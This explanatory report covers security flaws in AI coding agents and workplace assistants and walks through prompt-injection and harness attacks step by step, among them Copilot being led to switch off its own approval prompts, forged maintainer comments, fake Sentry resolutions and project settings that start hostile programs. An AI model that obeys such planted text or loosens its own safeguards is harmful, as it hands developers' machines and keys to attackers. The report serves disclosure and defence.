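# Security flaws in AI coding and workplace assistants: how they arise, how they are fixed, and why new ones keep appearing

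## What can an AI coding or collaboration assistant do, and who can send it text?

An AI coding assistant connects a large language model (software trained to continue text) to a programmer's work. Early versions finished lines of code. Current ones, called coding agents, take a task in plain English, read the software project, edit its files and run commands. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, Google makes Gemini CLI, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub makes GitHub Copilot. Cursor is a code editor with an agent inside it, and OpenCode is an open-source agent. Workspace assistants do comparable office work in email, chat and document software, and can read what their user can read. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the main example in this report. The two kinds of assistant increasingly overlap. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers,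 people who use Codex for work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, at about 20% of its users.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents at work every week and 68% every day. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily use at 37% in April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, and at 40% among developers. JetBrains' higher figure therefore deserves some caution, and the company also sells AI coding tools. Directions on Microsoft (2026) counted 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats in July, roughly 7% of the suite's commercial customers.

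### The agent loop

Autocomplete makes a single pass. The code around the cursor goes in, a suggestion comes out, and nothing happens until the programmer accepts it. An agent works in a loop, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex in detail:

1. The program around the model gathers text into one long document, the prompt. It holds the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request.
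2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call: a structured request such as "run this command in the shell".
3. The program executes the call. The model has no access to the disk or the network except through this step.
4. The program appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

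Engineers call the program surrounding the model the harness. For example, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

At each step of the loop, Codex keeps the previous prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, because that makes the model cheaper to run. This is awkward for security because a sentence from a web page the agent opened at step 4 is still in the prompt at step 40, alongside the developer's request, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space. Each piece of text is labeled with a role, and the roles in descending priority are system, developer, user and assistant. The model learns in training to give text the weight its label indicates, but no separate mechanism enforces this.

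The labels also aren't a reliable guide to who wrote the text. Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session as a user message, the same role given to what the developer types. If the developer downloaded the project, a stranger may have written that file.

### One bug report from start to finish

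A developer who maintains an open-source project with a public issue tracker, where users report bugs, might tell a coding agent to "fix the bug in the newest report". The agent fetches the report and the comments under it. It then runs the project's tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, perhaps looks up an error message on the web, edits the code and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the same sequence, without the issue tracker and web search, for the request "fix the failing tests".

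Add-ons let text reach the assistant from more sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. An MCP server is the program or remote service that offers those tools; a company might use one for its issue tracker and another for its chat. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of job. A plugin bundles skills, MCP servers and other extensions into one package, usually installed from a marketplace.

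| What the agent reads | Who writes it | Can a stranger write it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | The developer | No |
| Built-in instructions | The vendor | No |
| Bug report and comments | Any user of the tracker | Yes, on a public project |
| Source code, README, settings, even file names | Contributors | Yes, if the project came from outside or accepts outside changes |
| Instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, rule files) | Contributors, or whoever shared the file online | Yes, on the same terms |
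| Skills and plugins | Their publishers | Yes |
| Web pages | Site owners, and people who post there | Yes |
| MCP tool descriptions and results | The server's operator, plus the authors of any data it fetches | Often |
| Output of tests and commands | The programs that ran | Indirectly, since output can repeat text from any row above |

Strangers can reach all but two of the nine rows. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects published flaws for most of the nine. Windsurf, another AI code editor, copied file names into the prompt, so a hostile file name was enough for an attack. In Cursor, one unread chat message could redirect an agent whose user had asked it to summarise the channel. Skills are particularly easy to publish because they require just a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

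A prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. It need not look like malware, and Liu and colleagues point out that a neutral sentence in the style of a project rule can pass for a legitimate requirement. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it because it has combined the visitor's data and its own commands in one string. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to break its own safety rules, but the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

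The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains the cause in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Models are useful because they follow instructions in content, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. He adds that the outcome varies from run to run, so a planted instruction may fail one day and work the next. Whether better training can ever remove the weakness is disputed.

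### What the agent can do

A misled chatbot that can only write text is mostly a nuisance, because the user can ignore a bad answer. A coding agent can edit the project's files, install packages, commit changes, send requests over the network and call whatever its MCP servers offer. Most importantly, it can run commands, and Anthropic's guide describes its terminal access as "Any command you could run". Those commands run under the developer's own account, so they can generally use passwords and keys that the developer's other tools have stored. Some damage is reversible, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, which the user can restore. These copies can't undo database changes, deployments or messages already sent.

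Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. It is close to the worst thing a software flaw can allow. A coding agent already runs commands on its user's computer as part of its normal work, so an attacker only has to influence which commands it runs.

Vendors put several controls between the model's requests and the machine:

- The trust prompt appears when the user starts an agent in a new project folder and asks whether the user trusts that folder. In Claude Code, some of the settings that the project supplies have no effect until the user agrees. MCP servers that the project defines have an approval prompt of their own.
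- An approval prompt asks the user to allow one particular action, such as running a command. The user can usually also allow that command from then on.
- Automatic approval hands the decision to software. In Claude Code's auto mode a second AI model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Anthropic has made this the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, so many users now see few approval prompts.
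- A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces it, whatever the model or the user has agreed to.

These controls cover different actions and leave gaps. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent's file tools need permission to write outside the project folder. That boundary is only a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that ships with Codex, but Bolin notes that it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

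Some agents run with no person there to ask. A build pipeline, or CI (continuous integration), is a set of servers that automatically test and release code when a project changes. These servers often hold the passwords and keys needed to publish the software. Claude Code has a non-interactive mode for such jobs, which takes one prompt, does the work and exits, without showing the trust prompt used in interactive sessions.

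### The lethal trifecta

Not every agent that reads a stranger's text is in danger of leaking data. Willison's rule of thumb for which ones are has become the most widely quoted idea in this area. He names three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

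An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the private data and send it away, a step known as exfiltration. Willison calls the combination the lethal trifecta and warns that users can easily assemble it by accident when they mix tools from different sources.

His example is an early flaw involving GitHub's official MCP server, which combined all three in one tool. An attacker files an issue in a public project. When the owner asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's text. The text contains instructions to read the owner's private projects, which the same server can also access. The agent then opens a pull request (a proposed code change that others can see) containing what it found there. The server was designed to provide each of these operations.

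The third capability, sending data out, is the one people underestimate. A tool that can load an image from a web address can leak stolen text by putting it in the address, and a link that the user clicks can leak it the same way. An email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by this method in a 2025 case, which Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* attributes to the same three capabilities. Vendors have usually responded to such reports by blocking the route the data took out, and Willison says almost all of them did so promptly. They can't do the same for a user who connects one company's email tool to another's web tool, a practice that MCP encourages.

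The trifecta covers only data theft, so it understates the risk from a coding agent. Even if the machine holds nothing private, an attacker who wants to run commands needs only a way to get text to the model and an agent that will run a command without a careful human check. An agent with an unrestricted shell and network access has the trifecta's second and third capabilities more or less by default, because the shell can fetch a stranger's page and send a file out.

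### Two families of flaw

When researchers find a flaw in one of these products, it may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for one known vulnerability that security scanners use to flag affected software. A CVE usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much the attacker gains. A score of 9.0 or above counts as critical. The score doesn't measure whether anyone has used the flaw. Neither the identifier nor the score shows which of two quite different problems caused the flaw.

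One family of flaws consists of ordinary software bugs in the harness. A project folder's settings can name programs to start, and a harness that acts on those settings too early runs a stranger's code without involving the model. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two such flaws, in which starting Claude Code inside a malicious project compromised the developer's machine despite the trust prompt. Anthropic had patched both by 16 December 2025. Datadog Security Labs found that, in both Codex and Claude Code, code from the project could run just after the user accepted the trust prompt and before they typed a first request, with no model response and no command approval. This is less clearly a bug, since the user did agree to trust the folder, but it's unclear how many users understand that they are agreeing to run its code.

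The other family is manipulation of the model, or prompt injection. The fault lies in what the model does with the text it is given, and the harness may work exactly as designed when it fetches a page, passes the text on, receives a tool call and executes it.

One way to tell the two kinds of flaw apart is to imagine an assistant whose model obeys only its user. Sonar's attacks would still work against it, but the GitHub attack would fail. The two kinds also differ in how they can be repaired. A software bug behaves the same way each time, so an engineer can reproduce it, fix it and write a test that detects it if it returns. Engineers can't do quite the same for a model whose response to the same text varies.

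Many published flaws combine a weakness in the model with a weakness in the program around it. Liu and colleagues describe one in GitHub Copilot where instructions hidden in a source file led the assistant to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands ran without the user's approval. The attack required both a model that followed the planted text and a program that let an agent loosen its own restrictions. An ordinary code change can protect the settings file, but the model remains just as susceptible to planted text.

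## How does text the assistant reads become a command on the developer's machine?

The GitHub Copilot flaw, in which planted text led the assistant to switch off its own approval step, has the same basic structure as most attacks that run code through a coding agent. They go through four steps:

1. An attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as a README, a chat message or a comment on a bug report.
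2. The agent reads the text while doing something the user asked for, and the model gives it too much authority. The model may treat it as an instruction, as a maintainer's advice or as the project's documentation.
3. The model requests an action that the text suggests and that looks like part of the task, such as changing a settings file or running a test script.
4. The harness carries out the action, or the editor reacts to it, and the attacker's code runs under the developer's account.

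Most of the victims in these attacks are doing ordinary work:

| Attack | What the user asks for | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot settings flaw (2025) | Help with a file or page that contains planted text | Copilot in agent mode |
| CurXecute (2025) | Anything that makes Cursor read the attacker's message | A connection from Cursor to Slack or a similar service |
| IDEsaster (2025) | Any task that leads the agent to planted text | An agent that can write project files without asking, a common default |
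| Agent Data Injection (2026) | The maintainer's fix from a public comment thread | The user's approval of one plausible command |
| Friendly Fire (2026) | A security review of someone else's library | Automatic approval switched on |
| Agentjacking (2026) | Repairs for the errors in an error-tracking service | A connection from the agent to that service |

### Copilot and its own settings file

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a researcher found the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773. The researcher first noticed that in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the project folder without an approval prompt. The changes went straight to disk instead of waiting for review. The researcher then looked for editor features that depend on files in that folder. One was an experimental setting,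 present in the ordinary version of the editor, that turns off all of Copilot's confirmations.

Copilot needed permission to run a command, but not to change the settings file that imposed this requirement. The text planted in a source file was an instruction to add the setting that removed the requirement and then run a command. The setting took effect at once. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started any program. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. In a further demonstration, the hijacked Copilot downloaded malware that put the machine under remote control.

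The researcher also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, so that a person looking at the file would miss them. This worked several times but was unreliable, because models often refused to follow the instructions. VS Code also typically marks such characters on screen.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking it, and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk had each found it too, so it probably wasn't hard to spot once people began checking which files an agent could write. The August record in the CVE catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs, listed no known exploitation.

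The August fix left other routes open. Embrace The Red had already told Microsoft about other files that Copilot could write to and that could lead to code execution, including the editor's lists of automated tasks and MCP servers. In November 2025 Marzouk announced, in a post collected by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, that he had bypassed the fix, and Microsoft released another under the number CVE-2025-64660. In December, *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* (veganmosfet, 2025) again demonstrated code execution, this time using text planted in a project's README. The user only had to download the project and ask Copilot to summarise it.

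Patching the editor also doesn't change the model. Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, tested several models against injected text in Copilot. He found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but that he could still trick it reliably, The Stack reported.

### CurXecute

Cursor had a similar flaw that summer, CVE-2025-54135, but here the attacker didn't need to put anything in the developer's files. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes it for Aim Labs, the team that had also found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An MCP server can be a program on the user's own machine, and Cursor keeps a settings file with the command that starts each one. Cursor ran the command for any new entry as soon as the entry appeared in that file, without asking for approval. When the agent suggested an edit to the file, Cursor wrote the edit to disk before the user had answered,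 so the command ran even if the user then clicked "reject".

In Aim Labs' example, the user has connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, through MCP. An attacker posts a message in a public channel. Cursor fetches it, and the message leads the model to "improve" the MCP settings by adding an entry containing the attacker's command. In the demonstration, the command only created an empty file. Abu points out that any connected service carrying outsiders' text could be used the same way, including issue trackers, support inboxes and search engines.

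Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. The Hacker News (2025) gives 29 July as the release date of version 1.3, which contained the fix. According to the official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor did ask before editing an existing settings file of this type but not before creating a new one, so the attack needed a project without one. The record also differs in listing 1.3.9 as the first safe version, which is the safer number to use when checking an old installation. The flaw's severity score is 8.6 out of 10.

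Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, treats the prompt injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker would have to combine with this one. On that view the bug was the missing approval, which Cursor could fix with ordinary code. That fix needed a second attempt. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a later flaw in versions up to 1.6.23, where Cursor's check for protected file names was case-sensitive. Some file systems ignore case, so a name with different capitalisation passed the check and still reached the protected file. Version 1.7 fixed this.

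### IDEsaster

In the Copilot and CurXecute attacks, the agent changed a file that controls the agent. Marzouk then looked at the editor around the agent, known as an integrated development environment (IDE), which has many settings of its own. He named the collection of flaws he found IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 in six months and that 24 had received CVE identifiers. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' Junie.

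Ordinary editor features can turn a file edit into an attack. Editors let a settings file name the program that does a routine job, such as checking PHP code for errors. If an agent follows planted text and changes that entry to a hostile file, the editor runs the file without the agent requesting a shell command. Editors can also leak data. A JSON data file can give the web address of a schema, which describes how the file should be structured, and the editor fetches that address automatically. An agent that has just read a password can write it into the address, and the editor then sends it to whoever runs the site.

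Neither feature is a bug in the usual sense, and both were reasonably safe while only the developer edited those files. Marzouk complains that vendors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years." Many agents could write files inside the project without asking, so these attacks needed no click from the user. His bypass of the August Copilot fix is another example, since it used the files that configure a whole workspace.

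Marzouk told The Hacker News that he had found attack chains of this kind in every AI editor he tested. Several vendors issued patches, while Anthropic added a security warning for the Claude Code cases. A more general fix is to block agents from writing to configuration files, wherever those files are, which NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists as a mandatory control.

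That control would block much of what the 2025 attacks did. It would do little against the three attacks researchers published in 2026, because in those attacks the agent runs the attacker's code directly as an ordinary step in its work.

### Agent Data Injection

A developer encounters an error that others have reported in a public project, and asks the agent to apply the fix the maintainer suggested in the comments. Specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution because anyone can comment. The agent fetches the comments, each with its author's name and role. If a suggested command comes from an unknown commenter, the agent refuses to run it.

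*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this precaution in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attacker posts a single comment whose body imitates the layout of the tool's own output, so that it seems to include a second comment in which a maintainer recommends a command. GitHub's records are correct, and a conventional program would find only the attacker's comment in them, but the model takes the text for two comments and carries out the user's request using the fake one.

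The paper defines the difference from ordinary prompt injection precisely. The model receives an instruction $I$ and some data. The data has a trusted part $D_T$, which the tool supplies (the author's name), and an untrusted part $D_U$, which anyone can write (the comment's body). The attacker can only add text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. In an ordinary injection the model responds as if that text belonged to the instruction:

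$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx LLM(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In an agent data injection it responds as if the text belonged to the trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

The sign $\|$ means that one text follows another, and $\approx$ means that the outputs are almost the same.

SQL injection also works by imitating structure. The standard defence is escaping, in which the program marks any punctuation in a visitor's text so that the database won't mistake it for structure. This works because a database follows exact rules. A language model estimates what the structure probably is, and Choi and colleagues found that it often treated punctuation as real structure even when it was escaped or wrong.

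Two experiments measured this. The first gave six models 157 test cases with simple tasks, such as naming the author of the first comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each supplied two of the models, all from late 2025 or slightly earlier. The models returned the attacker's false value in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks in JSON data and 33.3% to 100% of attacks in simplified web pages. The second experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With no added defence, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections.

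Those percentages come from simulations with models that their makers have since replaced. For the three coding agents, the paper shows that the attack works but gives no success rate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

By default, all three coding agents required approval before running the command, but this did not help much. Claude Code's approval prompt described the command as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer" because the misled model had written that description. A developer would have had to open the comment thread in a browser to see who really wrote the comment. The researchers also forged the record of an agent's own earlier steps, which matters for agents that review pull requests.

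### Friendly Fire

Choi and colleagues' attack works on a developer who wants to follow a maintainer's advice. The AI Now Institute chose a more cautious victim, who suspects that a library may be unsafe and asks an agent to check it. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published this work, called Friendly Fire, on 8 July 2026. It used Linux and standard installations, with no plugins, MCP servers or special configuration:

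| Agent | Versions | Models | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

Both modes are forms of automatic approval.

The researchers added files to geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up geographic coordinates. One was a script that appears to run well-known code-checking tools but also starts a hostile program. They put the source code of a harmless program with the same name beside the hostile one, so that the hostile program seemed to be built from that code. They also added a short note to the README recommending the script to contributors as a security check. The user asked the agent only to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the README, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without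 asking the user.

The researchers built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. More capable models sometimes came closer to catching it. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files did not belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 identified that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the project contained prompt injections, neither found any.

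Khlaaf and Milanov write that they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no count, so the success rate is unknown. They ended the attack once their program ran. In a sandbox, the program would have had only the access the sandbox allowed, unless it escaped. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, though it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies.

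The institute concludes that organisations should not let agents that can run code read any untrusted material, and it argues against the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagreed with part of this in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He accepts that no model update will remove the weakness, but he blames one common setup, in which an agent reads untrusted data and runs commands on a sensitive machine with only a classifier as protection. His reading fits the evidence better, because security analysts routinely examine hostile programs on isolated machines.

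### Agentjacking

Friendly Fire requires the attacker to get a modified library to the victim. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) introduced Agentjacking, which only requires the attacker to send an error report.

Sentry is a service that collects crash and error reports from running software. Websites have to report errors from their visitors' browsers, so the key for sending reports sits in the page's public code. Sentry intends this because the key only allows submitting reports, not reading them, but it also lets anyone submit a false one. An attacker writes a report with a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own advice and contains a command. When a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the section as guidance and runs the command. The command downloads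 and runs the attacker's package, which can then read the cloud and GitHub keys stored on the machine.

The attack succeeded in 85% of Tenet's controlled tests across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, but that figure comes from public Sentry data, so it presumably includes organisations whose developers have never connected an agent to Sentry. In Tenet's tests, however, more than 100 agents, some at very large companies, acted on the injected errors. CPO Magazine reported in June that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

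Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June, according to The Next Web. Sentry accepted that the problem was real but would not change the underlying design, calling such a fix "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one specific string. It's hard to see how Sentry could fix the problem completely, since error reports have to carry whatever text the failing program produced.

The same approach works on other services whose records include outsiders' text. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a follow-up attack that Tenet presented in August. When the firewall company Cloudflare blocks a hostile web request, it copies the request word for word into a log. An analyst who asks an agent to review the blocked requests therefore gives it the attacker's text. The agent could then redirect the company's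 web and email traffic to the attacker and report the problem as solved. The attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, using the setup that Cloudflare recommends. Tenet recommends, among other measures, that a person approve every command, but the misleading approval prompts in Choi and colleagues' tests suggest that this will only sometimes help.

### Why the newer attacks give no orders

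The planted text in the 2026 attacks includes a command or points to a script, along with false information that, if true, would make running the attacker's code a reasonable way to do what the user asked. It contains no instruction to drop the user's request and do something else.

One reason is that defences have become better at catching injected instructions. Companies now train models to distinguish instructions from data, which is probably why ordinary injections almost never worked on GPT-5.2 in Choi and colleagues' tests. Filters also look for instructions. One that they tested, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 data injections. Khlaaf and Milanov kept direct instructions out of their README because they expected existing safeguards to flag them.

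Checking the agent's actions doesn't solve the problem either. Choi and colleagues tested a defence in which another AI model compares each action with the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent was still doing the user's task, only with false data. It sent the other 14 to a person for review, but gave the right reason for just one.

Attackers can still succeed with blunt orders against weaker agents. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, was annoyed by AI-generated code and added an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but the AI Now Institute notes that other agents did not.

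## How can a project folder attack the developer who opens it?

The attacks in the previous section all had to mislead the model. A project folder can also contain settings for the harness, which follows them exactly every time it runs, so an attack through those settings depends little or not at all on what the model does.

Teams keep settings in the project folder so that a new member who downloads the project gets the same tools and rules as everyone else. Most developers download projects with git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and call this cloning. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research, which found several of the flaws below, warn that developers think of settings files as metadata and rarely review them as closely as code.

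### Settings that start programs

CurXecute worked only if the agent added an entry to Cursor's MCP settings. With CVE-2025-64109, a flaw in the beta of Cursor's command-line version (Cursor CLI), an attacker could instead put a finished settings file in the project. When a developer cloned the project and opened it in Cursor CLI, the attacker's program started immediately, without warning. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists 2025.09.17-25b418f as the fixed version.

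Claude Code had a trust prompt, but between July and October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu's team reported three flaws in which it failed to protect the user.

The first flaw involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work, such as to tidy a file's layout after every edit. A project's settings file can define a hook, including one that runs at the start of a session. The trust prompt of the time mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Since Claude Code asked before running ordinary shell commands, the researchers expected it to ask about hooks too. They wrote a hook to open the calculator. When they chose "Yes, proceed" at the trust prompt, the calculator opened with no further question. Anthropic responded in August with a stronger warning, which also mentioned that commands in the project's MCP file might run.

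The second flaw bypassed the stronger warning. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that a team doesn't have to answer the same question on every machine, and the project itself could supply those settings. When the researchers tried this, the server's command ran and opened the calculator on top of the trust prompt before they could read it. Anthropic's fix in September made every MCP server wait for the user's answer (CVE-2025-59536).

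The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies an account to Anthropic's servers, without running a command. A project could change the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. An attacker who supplied their own address therefore received the key. They could use it to run up charges and, if it belonged to a team's shared Anthropic workspace, to access all the files there. Anthropic doesn't let anyone download files that people have uploaded, but in a test workspace the researchers asked Claude to copy one and then downloaded the copy. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has accepted the trust prompt (CVE-2026-21852).

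### TrustFall and the wording of the trust prompt

In the second and third of these flaws, the harness acted before the user had answered the trust prompt. *TrustFall* (2026), from the security company Adversa AI, examines what happens after the user accepts it. The company's Rony Utevsky tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. All four started a project's own MCP servers as soon as the user accepted, before the model had done anything. These servers are ordinary programs that run with the user's full access and no sandbox, so they can read stored keys and the code of unrelated projects.

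All four prompts had yes as the preselected answer, so pressing Enter was enough. They differed in how much they told the user:

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | "Yes, I trust this folder" |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

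Gemini CLI's prompt is the most useful because a careful reader can see what is about to start. But the reader has to judge by the name, and an attacker can call a hostile server "linter", the usual word for a tool that checks code for mistakes.

Claude Code's prompt in version 2.1 begins "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can reach the whole machine. Claude Code normally asks for separate approval of a project's MCP servers, but the project's settings can still grant it in advance. Check Point's researchers had used these same settings. Anthropic's September 2025 fix changed when the servers start but left the settings in place.

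Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it offered the option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. This looks like the warning Anthropic wrote in response to the hooks report. If so, the redesign removed part of an earlier security fix.

Anthropic is stricter about some other settings. A project can't turn on auto mode, and one that tries to switch off all approval prompts triggers a second warning, in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Adversa AI argues that Anthropic warns about the wrong settings, because those without the second warning are more dangerous. That is a little overstated, since a hijacked model with no approval prompts can also run any command. But an attacker who uses the MCP settings doesn't have to hijack the model first, and it's hard to see why those settings should get weaker treatment. Anthropic replied that the two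 settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

An organisation can switch off this automatic approval on all its machines with centrally managed Claude Code settings, which a project cannot override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he rarely sees organisations use the settings this way. On build servers, which run Claude Code without a trust prompt, the attack doesn't need the keypress.

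### MCPoison and approval of something that later changes

Suppose the prompt does list every program and the user checks each one. Someone can still change a program afterwards. Check Point Research found this problem in Cursor in July 2025 and named it MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). The attack went as follows:

1. An attacker who can write to a shared project adds a harmless MCP server to its settings.
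2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker replaces the harmless command with a hostile one and keeps the server's name.
4. Cursor has tied the approval to the name, so it runs the new command without asking. It does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

The attacker needs write access to the project, either as a team member or through a stolen account, so fewer people can use this flaw than the ones above. But the colleague has done everything right, including reading the command.

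Cursor fixed the MCPoison flaw in version 1.3, which also fixed CurXecute. Cursor now asks for approval again whenever a server's entry changes. But an entry can start a script stored elsewhere in the project, and a check on the entry would presumably miss a change to the script. For Claude Code, Adversa AI recommends a one-time approval for each server name. If that approval were tied only to the name, it would have the same weakness that Cursor had to fix.

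### Git settings that run commands

Coding agents run git constantly, to see which files have changed or to record their work. Git can run other programs as part of these operations. For example, it has its own hooks, which are scripts it starts at set moments, such as after a switch to another version of the project. Cloning a project copies neither its hooks nor its local settings file, so an attacker has to get them onto the machine some other way.

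The security company Novee found one way a project folder can attack a developer who uses Cursor (CVE-2026-26268). A git repository, which stores a project's history and settings, can exist as a folder of plain files called a bare repository. An attacker can put one inside an ordinary project, along with hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. Cloning the project copies the bare repository like any other folder. If the agent then runs even a routine git command inside that folder, git runs the attacker's hooks. An instruction file in the project can suggest running the command there. Cursor's advisory describes a related problem, in which a hijacked agent inside the sandbox could write to git's settings and hooks, and git would later run them outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

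GitLab (2026) found a flaw it named ConfigPoisoning (CVE-2026-102437) in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop git client for developers who work with AI assistants. The flaw requires no agent action. The developer only has to look at a diff, the display that compares the old and new versions of a file.

Git lets a project assign a file to a filter, a command that converts the file's contents before git stores or compares them. The assignments are stored in a file in the project, and git's local settings define the command each filter runs. If an attacker has set that command, it runs when the developer opens the diff of an affected file, because git filters the file to prepare the comparison.

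Every time DeepSeek-Reasonix called git, its code disabled four features that run commands. Those features have fixed names, so a programmer can list them in advance. Filters can also run commands, but whoever wrote the project chooses their names, so no list written in advance can contain them. A comment in the code acknowledged this gap. When GitLab's researchers ran the same git command with all the existing protections, the test program ran twice, once for each side of the comparison.

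The flaw is harder to exploit through cloning, because a clone includes the file that assigns filters but not the local settings that define them. The attacker has to deliver the project as an archive, through a synchronised folder or by some similar route. However, GitLab points out that a hijacked coding agent already running on the machine can write the hostile settings into a project that the developer cloned in the normal way.

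DeepSeek-Reasonix released fixes on 30 September 2026, in Studio 2.21.0 and version 1.39.3 of its npm package (npm is the main distribution service for JavaScript software). For other tools that call git, GitLab recommends finding every filter name the project uses and overriding each one, or reading the file contents without git's filters. GitLab has found the same weakness in several other widely used agents and is withholding the details until each is fixed.

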